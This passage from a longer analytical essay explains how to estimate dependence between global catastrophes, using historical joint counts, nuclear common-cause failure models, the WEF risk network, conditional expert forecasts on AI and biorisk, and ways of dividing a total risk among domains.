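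Hardly any event in recorded history would meet the 2022 tournament's definition of a catastrophe, so an analyst has to lower the threshold until there are events to count. At about a million deaths, for example, Samotsvety found four pandemics in a hundred years. The analyst then marks every year with a war or an epidemic above the threshold and counts the years that have both. If wars and epidemics are independent, the expected number of joint years is

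war years × epidemic years / total years

Suppose a 200-year record has 30 war years and 36 epidemic years. If wars and epidemics were independent, the expected number of years with both would be 30 × 36 / 200, or 5.4. If the record has 11 such years, the lift (the probability of an epidemic in a war year, divided by its probability in any year) is 11 / 5.4, or about 2. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large excess.

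To find out whether famine is a shared driver that explains the excess, the analyst repeats the count separately for years with and without famine.

| | Years | War | Epidemic | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 200 | 30 | 36 | 11 | 5.4 |
| Famine | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| No famine | 160 | 10 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

Within each group of years, wars and epidemics coincide exactly as often as they would if they were independent. They coincide more often than that in the whole record because both are more common during famines. If some excess had remained within the groups, wars and epidemics might affect each other directly or share another cause.

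Splitting the record in this way can also hide a real effect. If wars cause famines and the famines cause epidemics, preventing wars would prevent epidemics, but the table could look the same. The analyst has to find out whether the famines began before or after the wars.

One catastrophe may take years to lead to another, so analysts can also count the epidemics that begin within, say, five years after a war, and the wars that begin within five years after an epidemic. If epidemics often follow wars but wars seldom follow epidemics, war is more likely to be the cause.

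A single overlap between long events can add several joint years to the count, as when a four-year war spans a three-year epidemic. One remedy is to shift the whole epidemic record by a random number of years, recount the joint years, and repeat this thousands of times. This keeps each event's length and shows how often chance alone would match the real count. Better record-keeping can also create a false excess of joint years, since historians know of more wars and more epidemics in recent centuries. Comparing years only with others from the same century reduces this problem.

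### What 200 years can show

Suppose two kinds of event each happen in 2% of years. If they are independent, the expected number of years with both in two centuries is 200 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.08. If the lift is five, meaning that one event raises the chance of the other from 2% to 10%, the expected number is 0.4.

| Joint years in 200 years | Independent | Lift of five |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.08 | 0.4 |
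| Chance of none | 92% | 67% |
| Chance of at least one | 8% | 33% |
| Chance of at least two | 0.3% | 6% |

Even with a fivefold lift, a joint year would appear in the record only about a third of the time, so finding none is weak evidence against such a lift. An analyst who initially thought independence and a fivefold lift equally likely should still give the fivefold lift a 42% chance after finding no joint years.

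Finding exactly one joint year would be more informative and would raise that chance to about 78%. But it would fail the usual 5% significance test, because one or more joint years would occur by chance 8% of the time. Two joint years would pass, but a fivefold lift produces that many only 6% of the time. The analyst would need about 2,800 years of reliable records to have an 80% chance of detecting such a lift.

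Allowing for a delay doesn't solve this. If the analyst counts epidemics that occur in the same year as a war or in the next five years, the expected number of matches under independence rises from 0.08 to about 0.46, so a single match is no longer surprising.

The 1918 influenza spread during the last year of the First World War, which is a striking coincidence. But many people suspect a link between wars and epidemics because they already know about 1918, so they can't also use it as independent confirmation.

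Lowering the threshold further makes the test much more likely to detect dependence, but the evidence is then about much milder events. If each kind of event happens in 10% of years, a fivefold lift produces about ten joint years in two centuries, compared with two under independence, and the test detects it more than nine times out of ten.

### From moderate events to extreme ones

Moderate events may be independent even when extreme ones are not. Suppose wars and epidemics each happen in 10% of years, and each is extreme once in 1,000 years. Half of the extreme wars and extreme epidemics come from a single shared cause that produces both, and everything else is independent. An extreme war then raises the chance of an extreme epidemic in the same year from 0.1% to about 50%, a 500-fold increase. But over 200 years, the expected number of years with both a war and an epidemic is 2.08, compared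 with 2 if there were no shared cause, and that difference is too small to detect.

Statisticians call the tendency of extremes to coincide tail dependence. To measure it, they take the chance that B exceeds a high threshold when A exceeds an equally rare one, and see what happens as the thresholds become more extreme:

tail dependence = limit of P(B is beyond its threshold given that A is beyond its threshold)

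Two standard models show how much the choice of formula matters. One uses the normal distribution, and the other uses Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, in which extreme values are more common. A and B have a correlation of 0.5 in both models. The table gives the chance that B is beyond its threshold when A is beyond its own.

| How often each event happens | Normal | Student's t |
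|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 20 | 24% | 34% |
| 1 year in 100 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 year in 1,000 | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

A 200-year record would contain about ten A events at the moderate level. B would accompany two or three of them under the normal model and three or four under the other model. It would be hard to tell the models apart from this record, even though they differ fivefold for events that happen once in 1,000 years.

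Data on moderate events can also overstate the dependence between extreme ones. Crowded army camps might link moderate wars with moderate epidemics, but a group that releases an engineered virus doesn't need a war to spread it. An analyst who applies a lift measured on moderate events to extreme ones has to argue that the same mechanism operates at both levels.

Extinction poses a further problem because nobody survives to record it. Suppose again that a fivefold lift gives an expected 0.4 joint years in two centuries, and that half of all joint years would kill everyone. Survivors' records would then contain only about 0.2 joint years on average, so survivors would tend to estimate a lift of 2.5 instead of five. If every joint year killed everyone, surviving records would contain none, however strong the dependence. This bias hardly affects events that kill a million people, but it makes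 a record with no joint years especially weak evidence about combinations that could cause extinction.

### Shared failures in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate how often rare failures coincide. They put the connections they know about into fault trees, such as two pumps that need the same power supply. For the shared causes they can't list in advance, they often use the beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, β, comes from causes that disable every component in the group. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Key Characteristics of the Parametric Models* gives the formulas, where Q is a component's total chance of failure:

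chance that a given component fails alone = (1 − β)Q

chance that all fail from a shared cause = βQ

Suppose two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, and 10% of those failures have a shared cause that disables both pumps (β = 10%). Shared causes then disable both pumps once in 10,000 demands. Separate failures coincide less than once in a million demands, so they add almost nothing. An engineer who assumed independence would expect to lose both pumps once in a million demands, which underestimates the rate by a factor of about 100.

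Even a small doubt about independence therefore matters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a very low calculated probability may be smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. If there is a 1% chance that the pumps are dependent, with a β of 10%, the chance of losing both roughly doubles, to two in a million.

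Engineers need many recorded failures to estimate the shared fraction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database of shared-cause failures at American nuclear plants since 1980. The NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* explains that analysts search plants' failure reports for cases in which a single cause made two or more components fail or deteriorate, close enough together in time to threaten the system's function. The analysts also allow for partial damage, delays between the failures, and doubt about whether the cause was shared.

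The NRC's estimates use a more flexible version, the alpha-factor model, which also allows for events that disable some but not all components. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines each alpha factor as the number of failure events that disable exactly k components, divided by the total number of failure events. If 95 events each disable one of two pumps and five disable both, the alpha factor for double failures is 5%. The corresponding β is 9.5%, because the five double failures account for 10 of the 105 individual pump failures.

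The fraction varies widely, even among similar machines. For one type of pump failure, Ma and colleagues give an alpha factor for double failures of 1.1% overall but 3.5% when the cause is environmental. Data are also getting scarcer because plants have fewer shared failures. Ma and colleagues count 164 in 1997–2001 and 13 in 2017–2020, and they warn that future estimates may need a new method. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses only the latest 15 years of data so that it reflects current performance, which leaves fewer events to count.

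No comparable database exists for global catastrophes. Engineers can compare many plants with similar pumps and test the pumps repeatedly, but there is only one human civilisation, and it has no global catastrophe on record from any of the listed causes. With no failures to count, nobody can calculate what fraction are shared. The domains also differ more than two pumps do, so a fraction estimated for natural pandemics and wars between countries might not apply to AI and engineered pathogens.

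Nuclear engineers face a similar difficulty with software, because there are few failure records from which to estimate the fraction. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the model to software in plants' digital control systems and emphasise the software attributes that could make several components fail together. A risk analyst could similarly look for features that two domains share, but would still need judgement to turn those features into a fraction.

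The beta-factor model can at least show how much a result depends on the unknown shared fraction. For two domains that each have a 10% chance of catastrophe, the total risk of at least one catastrophe is 19% if the shared fraction is zero, 18.2% if it is 10%, and 14.7% if it is 50%. The chance of both catastrophes changes much more proportionally, rising from 1% to 1.8% and then 5.3%. Uncertainty about the fraction therefore matters much more when planning for both catastrophes at once than when estimating only the total risk.

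### The World Economic Forum's risk network

The most ambitious attempt to estimate dependence from history is *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2015), which covers 50 global risks. It starts with a World Economic Forum survey in which more than 1,000 experts rated the likelihood of the risks on a scale from 1 to 5 and chose up to ten pairs that they thought influenced each other most. The researchers linked two risks if even one expert chose the pair, which gave 515 links out of a possible 1,225.

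They then searched news, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide whether each risk was active in every month from 2000 to 2012, which gave 7,800 entries. The risks included corruption, cyber attacks and an ageing population, and "active" usually meant something much milder than a global catastrophe.

The researchers compare their model to house fires, some of which start by themselves while others spread from burning neighbours. They convert each risk's average score to a number p between 0 and 1. If k of its neighbours are active, the chance that an inactive risk becomes active in the next month is

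1 − (1 − p)^(a + kb)

where a controls how often risks start by themselves and b controls how easily they spread. A third number controls how long an active risk lasts. All three numbers are the same for every risk, and the researchers chose the values that made the actual history most probable.

The best monthly values were about 0.0030 for a and 0.0012 for b. A risk with a p of 0.5 would therefore have a 0.2% chance of starting in a given month if no neighbour were active and a 0.7% chance if six were. With three or more active neighbours, contagion contributes more to that chance than the risk's tendency to start by itself.

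The recorded history was about 90 times as probable under the model with contagion as under the best version without it (the log-likelihoods were −415.6 and −420.1, and e^4.5 is about 90). An extra adjustable parameter always improves the fit somewhat, but if there were no contagion, an improvement this large would occur less than 1% of the time. In simulations, an average of 13.8 risks were active with contagion and 10.75 without it. The researchers had refitted the version without contagion, and its risks started by themselves 2.5 times as readily as in the version with contagion, so the difference of about three doesn't measure how many risks contagion adds.

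*Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2017) uses the fitted model to attribute about a quarter of activations to the risks themselves and three-quarters to contagion from other risks. If this were right, and if it applied to global catastrophes, estimating each domain separately would miss most of the danger.

The model leaves out causes that the risks share. If a recession made several risks more likely over the following year, the first one to become active would look like the cause of the others. More thorough news coverage in some years could have the same effect. The better fit is good evidence that risks tend to start when others are active, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of them start because of the others. Fitting the model separately to months with and without a recession would be a useful check.

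Overlapping definitions can also be mistaken for contagion. In the later version described in *Evolution of threats in the global risk network* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2018), a large data breach at a bank could count as both a cyber attack and data theft, and "failure of global governance" included the failure to resolve wars, which had their own heading. If one episode activates two headings in different months, the model may treat it as one risk spreading to another.

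The 7,800 entries also contain much less information than 7,800 independent observations would. Most risks in the 2013 network stayed active or inactive for long periods, so most entries repeat the previous month's value. Some entries come from annual statistics, with one figure used for all 12 months.

The experts' knowledge of the period makes the fit look better than it is. Szymanski and colleagues tested the answers experts gave for the Forum's 2013 report against events from 2000 to 2012. They describe the experts' likelihoods as a nearly perfect forecast, but the experts already knew about the events and may have based their scores and links on them. A fair test would compare the unchanged 2013 answers with events in later years.

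The links need a separate test. An analyst could keep the experts' likelihoods, shuffle the links among the risks, and refit the model many times. If the shuffled networks fitted as well as the real one, the experts' choice of links would add nothing. None of the four models that Szymanski's group describes in detail uses shuffled links. One omits the links but keeps the likelihoods, and another uses neither the experts' likelihoods nor their links.

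The model's ranking of dangerous risks also comes largely from the experts. Severe income disparity ranks as the most contagious risk, and it is active 90% of the time in the simulations. Because the model uses the same b for every link, a risk ranks high if experts think it is likely and link it to many other risks they think are likely. Risks that experts think are likely also last longer in the model. The history was never used to estimate the effect of income disparity separately, and there would be few months without such a persistent risk to use for comparison.

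The same limitation affects a calculation that Niu's group presents as separating causation from correlation. They set one risk's likelihood to zero and measure how much less often contagion activates the others. The risks affected most are always the ones experts had linked to it, because contagion in the model travels only along those links. The links also have no direction, so the experts' choices can't show whether food shortages lead to migration or the reverse.

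Later versions use newer surveys. The 2017 network has only 30 risks but links 63% of the possible pairs, compared with 42% in 2013. Some of the change may come from the survey itself, because the Forum later asked each expert for three to six pairs instead of up to ten.

In their 2018 paper, Niu and colleagues estimate that the error in the fitted numbers is no more than about 20%. To measure it, they generated artificial histories from the fitted model, refitted the model to them, and discarded the worst third of the results. This test shows how much chance affects the estimates if the model is correct, but it can't detect a driver that the model omits.

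They also compare the number of activations each month with the model's predictions. In the model without contagion, the most extreme month is 2.67 standard deviations above the average, which they consider too improbable because a given month has only a 0.38% chance of being that high. But there are 156 months, and if they were independent, at least one would be that high about 45% of the time. The months aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but this comparison is still much weaker evidence for contagion than the original test.

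Brissette, Niu and colleagues (2021) applied the 2020 network to Covid-19 in *Heuristic assessment of choices for risk network control*. They kept infectious disease permanently active and calculated the cost of calming the network by acting on seven other risks, including unemployment and the failure of financial institutions. These seven, chosen to roughly represent governments' responses, did worse than an average random set. They caution that governments may not have acted on those seven and that the model assigns every risk the same cost. They also say that experts need to keep revising the links and probabilities.

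The network is most useful for suggesting which connections to study. It can't be used to estimate the lift between domains in a catastrophe table, because their worst outcomes don't appear in its historical data. In the 2013 version, "unforeseen consequences of nanotechnology" has only two neighbours, and Niu and colleagues note that later networks dropped several risks from new technology, most of which had not yet occurred. A modelled link between AI and engineered pandemics would rest almost entirely on the experts' opinion that the link exists. Asking them how likely one catastrophe would be if the other happened would at least produce a number for that pair.

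## Testing dependence by asking forecasters

Forecasters can give a number for the dependence between two catastrophes that have never happened. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) treats such dependence as a property of one person's beliefs. Two experts who know different things can therefore disagree about whether AI and biological catastrophes are dependent without either making a mistake. An analyst has to question each forecaster separately and combine the answers afterwards.

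### Eleven questions about one pair

For two domains, A and B, and a suspected driver, each forecaster gives:

- P(A) and P(B);
- P(B given A) and P(B given not A);
- the probability of the driver, and the probability of A with the driver present and with it absent;
- the probability of B in each of the four combinations of A and the driver.

The last seven answers are enough to calculate the first four. Asking for all eleven lets the analyst see whether a person's quick answers match their detailed ones.

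All the questions need the same period and severity, and the conditional ones also need a date for A. Without one, "if an AI catastrophe happens by 2100" includes a catastrophe in 2099, which leaves hardly any time for a pandemic to follow. The rule for assigning catastrophes to domains also affects the answers. If a virus designed by AI counts as both an AI catastrophe and a biological one, a forecaster may give a high P(B given A) simply because the two categories overlap.

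People find conditional probabilities hard. Werner's group notes that rephrasing questions as frequencies has helped with single quantities, so it is worth trying here. The forecaster imagines 10,000 equally likely futures and sorts them. Someone who believed the three-domain example, with a great-power war as the driver, would sort them like this:

| | Futures | With a biological catastrophe | Chance |
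|---|---|---|---|
| War and an AI catastrophe | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| War, no AI catastrophe | 1,600 | 160 | 10% |
| No war, an AI catastrophe | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| No war, no AI catastrophe | 7,600 | 76 | 1% |
| *All futures* | 10,000 | 280 | 2.8% |

Of 10,000 futures, 800 have an AI catastrophe, and 44 of those (5.5%) also have a biological one. Of the other 9,200, 236 (about 2.6%) have a biological catastrophe. The overall rate of biological catastrophe is therefore 2.8%, and the lift is 5.5 / 2.8, or almost 2.

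### The coherence check

The two conditional answers must average back to P(B), with each weighted by how likely its condition is:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

In the example, 0.08 × 5.5% + 0.92 × 2.565% = 2.8%. The formula also means that P(B given A) can't be more than P(B) / P(A), which here is 35%. An answer of 40% would imply a 3.2% chance of both an AI catastrophe and a biological one, which is higher than the 2.8% chance of a biological catastrophe overall.

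Below the ceiling, the check is weak when A is rare. If the forecaster doubled P(B given A) from 5.5% to 11%, P(B given not A) would only have to fall from 2.6% to 2.1% to keep P(B) unchanged. Few people hold beliefs that precise, so rounding can hide a large error in P(B given A), the answer that matters most.

Asking forecasters the reverse question gives a stronger check. The lift must be the same in both directions, so if an AI catastrophe nearly doubles the chance of a biological one, a biological catastrophe must nearly double the chance of an AI one, from 8% to 15.7%. This holds even if only one of them could cause the other. Many people will find this symmetry odd, and some will mix up the two conditional probabilities, a mistake psychologists call confusion of the inverse.

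If the answers conflict, the forecaster should decide which one to change. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) took this approach in a survey about human extinction from AI. The survey software checked that each person's overall probability of extinction was larger than their probability that the condition and extinction would both occur, and asked them to revise their answers if it wasn't. The researchers then contacted anyone whose answers still conflicted. They didn't ask for P(B given not A), so they could only catch people whose P(B given A) was too high to fit their other answers.

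### The driver test

If the driver fully explains the link, knowing whether A occurred doesn't change the estimate once the driver is known. In the table, the biological risk is 10% with a war and 1% without one, whether or not an AI catastrophe occurs. The AI catastrophe mattered only as evidence of a war, raising the probability of one from 20% to 50%.

Another forecaster might say that, if there is a war, the biological risk is 20% with an AI catastrophe and 7.5% without one. These still average to 10%, because an AI catastrophe happens in a fifth of the war futures. But the biological risk now depends on whether there is an AI catastrophe, even given a war. This could mean that an AI catastrophe directly affects the biological risk, or that a second driver besides war affects both.

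The driver may also be too broad. Suppose half of the possible wars are mild, with a 10% AI risk and a 5% biological risk, and half are severe, with 30% and 15%. Within each kind of war, the two catastrophes are independent. But if forecasters are asked only about "war", the biological risk is 12.5% with an AI catastrophe and 9.4% without one, because an AI catastrophe is evidence that the war is severe. The analyst should try splitting the driver into narrower categories before concluding that A causes B.

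Passing this test doesn't prove that the driver came first, as with the famine years in the historical test. Asking forecasters about the driver at a date before A avoids this problem.

The dependence in the example comes entirely from not knowing whether there will be a war. With one yes-or-no driver D that explains the whole link, its size is

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(D) × P(not D) × (rise in A's risk with D) × (rise in B's risk with D)

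In this example, dependence adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.09, or 0.216 percentage points, to the chance of both catastrophes. The total is 0.44%, almost twice the 0.224% it would be if the catastrophes were independent. If the forecaster became certain that there would or wouldn't be a war, one of the first two factors would be zero and the dependence would disappear.

D can also be a fact that the forecaster is unsure about, such as whether governments can act quickly in an emergency. If that uncertainty bears on both AI and pandemics, the forecaster should revise one estimate after a catastrophe in the other domain, even if they have never thought of any link between the two.

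### When forecasters' answers rise and fall together

The correlation across domains in the 2022 tournament only compares forecasters, though people often mistake it for dependence between the catastrophes. Temperament is one possible explanation for the correlation. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggests that openness to unusual ideas may strongly influence whether people accept arguments for these risks, and that anxious people may start from the view that the world is dangerous. The reader also points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been an unusual group. Shared reading is another possible explanation. Another comment quotes the tournament's finding that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup,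 and that movement has written a great deal about all of these dangers.

The correlation can still be a clue, because people may disagree about a driver. Suppose two forecasters accept the three-domain example, except that one puts the chance of war at 10% and the other at 40%.

| Chance of war | AI | Biological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1% |
| 40% | 11% | 4.6% | 4% |

The second forecaster gives higher figures in every domain. This correlation arises because the two forecasters disagree about war and both believe the domains are dependent. A habitual worrier would also give higher figures in every domain, even without believing in dependence.

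To tell the two cases apart, an analyst can ask every forecaster for the chance of war and then compare those who gave similar answers. If their AI and biological risk estimates are no longer correlated, disagreement about war probably explains the original correlation. If the correlation remains, it may come from temperament, shared reading or a cause nobody asked about. Written reasons can also help, because people who fear several catastrophes may name the same cause for all of them, but only the conditional questions can show how much dependence each person believes in.

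### How well people judge dependence

In *Assessing dependence* (2000), Clemen, Fischer and Winkler ran two experiments comparing six ways of asking people about dependence. According to Werner's review, the participants were MBA students with some statistical training, who judged how pairs such as people's height and weight or the prices of two stocks were related. The researchers could then compare the answers with real data.

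Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate of the six methods. The students also found it the easiest, and it didn't lead them into contradictions. Conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Joint probabilities ("what is the chance that both are low?") were the least accurate. Experience with the quantities and training in the method both helped somewhat.

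That is weaker evidence against the eleven questions than it seems, because correlations describe rare events poorly. In the three-domain example, the correlation between AI and biological catastrophes is only 0.05, although one nearly doubles the chance of the other. Even if biological catastrophes happened only in futures with an AI catastrophe, the correlation would be 0.58. Someone can have good intuitions about height and weight without knowing how correlations behave for rare events.

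Verbal scales have a similar problem. A method for estimating human error in industrial plants, which Werner's group describes, converts words into conditional probabilities:

P(B given A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1)

K is 19 for "low" dependence, 6 for "medium" and 1 for "high". If P(B) is 2.8%, "low" dependence gives a conditional probability of 7.7% for B, and "medium" gives 16.7%. The correct answer in the three-domain example is 5.5%, a lift of almost 2, which would fall between "zero" and "low".

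Conditional probabilities are still the best choice for catastrophes, but forecasters need help estimating them. Werner's group cites an earlier experiment in which a table of joint probabilities greatly improved people's conditional answers, which is a reason to use something like the table of 10,000 futures. Asking more people also helps. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that averaging improves judgements of correlation, and that adding experts generally helps much more than adding methods.

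None of these experiments involved unprecedented events. The results show which question formats people struggle with when a right answer exists, and forecasting catastrophes is unlikely to be easier.

### Extinction risk if advanced AI arrives

Most conditional forecasts about global catastrophes estimate how a driver would change one risk, and seldom how one catastrophe would change the chance of another.

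After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, or that transforms the economy as much as such AI would. Hadshar compares the answers with the same participants' earlier forecasts of extinction from AI.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
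|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

When forecasters assume AGI by 2070, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 rises more than fourfold among the 78 superforecasters, from 0.225% to 1%, and threefold among the experts, who numbered only 21 to 23. Someone who held both of the superforecasters' medians could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, since 0.225% / 1% is 22.5%. For the experts' medians, the limit is 33%.

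The increase is hard to interpret because the two questions were worded differently. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI. The follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about the probability of "human extinction" given AGI, and didn't mention a cause. If the superforecasters took this literally, their answers should be compared with their estimates for extinction from any cause, which also had a median of 1%. The fourfold increase assumes that they answered about extinction caused by AI, which they may well have done, given the topic.

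### Epidemic risk if AI helps with biology

The epidemic results above come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The forecasts were for 2028, and participants considered 13 scenarios for what AI could do by early 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

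When experts assumed that AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.25%, about four times as high. When they also assumed protection against misuse of the AI models and mandatory screening of orders for genetic material, the estimate was 0.4%, only 1.3 times the original.

The median estimate of 1.5% assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists. Someone who held both this estimate and the 0.3% baseline could give that scenario at most a 20% chance. But OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team, and anyone who held both estimates should have raised theirs from 0.3% most or all of the way to 1.5% on learning this.

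A later survey suggests that people may not change their forecasts that much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the event was slightly broader and included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The respondents were not necessarily the same people as before, and they may not have known about the o3 result or may have expected good safeguards. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that conditional forecasts accurately predict how people will change their minds.

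Parry's group could also observe a change of mind directly. The nonprofit Active Site was running a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use AI models. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

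Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, their median would be 0.7%. So a fivefold advantage in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

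### Conditional trees

McCaslin's group first interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and arranged some of them in a conditional tree, a diagram that branches according to whether each event happens. Eight superforecasters sceptical of AI risk and 11 worried experts then gave conditional forecasts for some of the questions. The table shows the average lift for extinction from AI under four of the conditions.

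| Condition | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2030, a panel expects extinction-level pathogens to be feasible soon at fairly low cost | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| By 2030, governments bring AI into nuclear weapons control, or nuclear experts worry about AI | 1.5 | – |
| By 2070, no aligned AGI exists | 0.8 | 1.5 |

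Between five and eight people gave each set of answers, so one person can dominate an average. The 13.4 comes almost entirely from a superforecaster who would raise their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 10%, a 100-fold increase, if the first event happened. They gave that event only a 0.5% chance. These answers are coherent, but they imply that half of the person's total AI risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, out of 0.1%) comes from cases where this event happens. Showing people such implications is probably more useful than asking whether their lift feels right.

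The pathogen question comes closest to showing a link between two domains, but some of the increase may come from a single catastrophe in which AI uses a pathogen. The increase therefore doesn't measure how often two separate catastrophes would coincide. The experts' 0.8 is based on five people, too few to show that experts see a link in the opposite direction.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered all 16 combinations of four conditions, estimating the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction from AI if it occurred. The probabilities had to total 100%, and the spreadsheet showed the overall risk implied by their answers. An analyst could use this larger version of the table of 10,000 futures to see whether one condition still matters once another is known. If extinction-level pathogens became feasible and AI systems also accidentally killed more than a million people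 without an effective response, the group's average estimate of the risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%.

In the main survey the average had been only 0.25%. Two people had since raised their estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Events in the months between might explain this, but McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that thinking through the scenarios may have changed people's minds.

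The process takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which questions are worth asking. McCaslin's group ranked them by value of information, which depends on how likely the condition is as well as on the lift. This value can be expressed as the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome that the answer would remove on average. In the three-domain example, learning whether there is a war would remove about 14% of the uncertainty about a biological catastrophe. Learning whether there is an AI catastrophe would remove less than 1%, mostly because the answer will usually be "no". When there is time for only a few questions, those about drivers should usually come first.

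Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes four pairs of public forecasting questions about the risk of extinction from AI. In each pair, one question is conditional on an event happening and the other on it not happening. Only one of those conditions will be met, so nobody can check the other forecast against the outcome.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) measured real changes of belief. In *CruxBench*, they had eight AI models propose events that might affect 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket, then compared each market's average price in the 24 hours before and after the event resolved. Even the events chosen by the best models moved prices only slightly more than a baseline with random timing did. The same method could show whether news about AI moves forecasts for pandemics, although other news on the same day would also move them.

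### Learning of an event and bringing it about

All of these conditional forecasts treat the condition as evidence. McCaslin's group didn't require the links in its trees to be causal. Governments and funders, however, usually want to know what would happen if they changed the condition.

In the three-domain example, someone who learns of an AI catastrophe should raise the biological risk to 5.5%, because a war has become more likely. Suppose instead that a saboteur was going to cause an AI catastrophe whether or not there was a war. The catastrophe would then be no evidence of war, and the biological risk would stay at 2.8%. Both calculations use the same rows of the table and differ only in the chance of war:

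- after learning of A: 50% × 10% + 50% × 1% = 5.5%
- after bringing A about: 20% × 10% + 80% × 1% = 2.8%

The second calculation is valid if war is the only thing that affects both risks and the war comes before the AI catastrophe. If the risks had another shared cause, the analyst would have to include that too.

Conditional forecasts can be misleading when read as advice, as the question about aligned AGI shows. The superforecasters thought extinction from AI was slightly less likely if no aligned AGI existed by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The forecast doesn't imply that stopping alignment research would make anyone safer.

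The laboratory trial is an even clearer case. If AI had helped novices a great deal in the trial, forecasters would have been more worried, but cancelling the trial would not have made an outbreak less likely.

The epidemic forecasts with safeguards are harder to interpret. If the experts imagined governments passing a law in an otherwise unchanged world, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is their estimate of the safeguards' effect. But in a world where governments pass such a law, people may also be more careful in other ways. If the experts assumed this, the safeguards alone would account for only part of the fall.

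Different wording can separate the two. The question can begin with "Suppose you learn that no AI catastrophe has happened by 2060" or with "Suppose a new technical method makes AI catastrophes impossible from tomorrow, and nothing else changes." A forecaster who believed the three-domain example would lower the estimate of biological risk in the first case, because peace would then be more likely, and leave it at 2.8% in the second.

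## Dividing the total into shares

In the three-domain example, where a great-power war would make AI, biological and nuclear catastrophes all more likely, the total risk is 11.8%. The three domain probabilities add up to 12.8% because futures with more than one catastrophe are counted more than once. To divide the total among the domains, an analyst has to decide how to count those futures.

### The 96 futures in dispute

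Out of 10,000 futures in the example, 1,180 contain at least one catastrophe.

| Catastrophes | Futures |
|---|---|
| AI only | 720 |
| Biological only | 220 |
| Nuclear only | 144 |
| AI and biological | 40 |
| AI and nuclear | 36 |
| Biological and nuclear | 16 |
| All three | 4 |

This divides the total exactly, but it has seven rows and most readers want three. The 1,084 futures with a single catastrophe are easy to assign. The other 96 could count in full toward every domain involved, count toward none of them, or be split equally among them. As with the attribution rules, no further evidence could show which is correct.

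| Percentage points | AI | Biological | Nuclear | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk alone | 8.00 | 2.80 | 2.00 | 12.80 |
| Fall on removal | 7.20 | 2.20 | 1.44 | 10.84 |
| Shapley value | 7.59 | 2.49 | 1.71 | 11.80 |

Risk alone is P(A), the chance that a domain produces a catastrophe. It counts each disputed future in full for every domain involved, so the domains' figures add up to more than the total. As percentages of the total, they are 68%, 24% and 17%, which sum to more than 108%.

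The fall on removal shows how much lower the total would be if one domain could not produce a catastrophe and the other risks stayed the same:

fall on removal = total risk − total risk without the domain

For nuclear war, this is 11.8% − 10.36%, or 1.44 percentage points. Each fall counts only the futures with no other catastrophe, so the falls add up to less than the total. Both falls are zero in the earlier case of two catastrophes that a war always sets off together.

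### Attributable fractions above 100%

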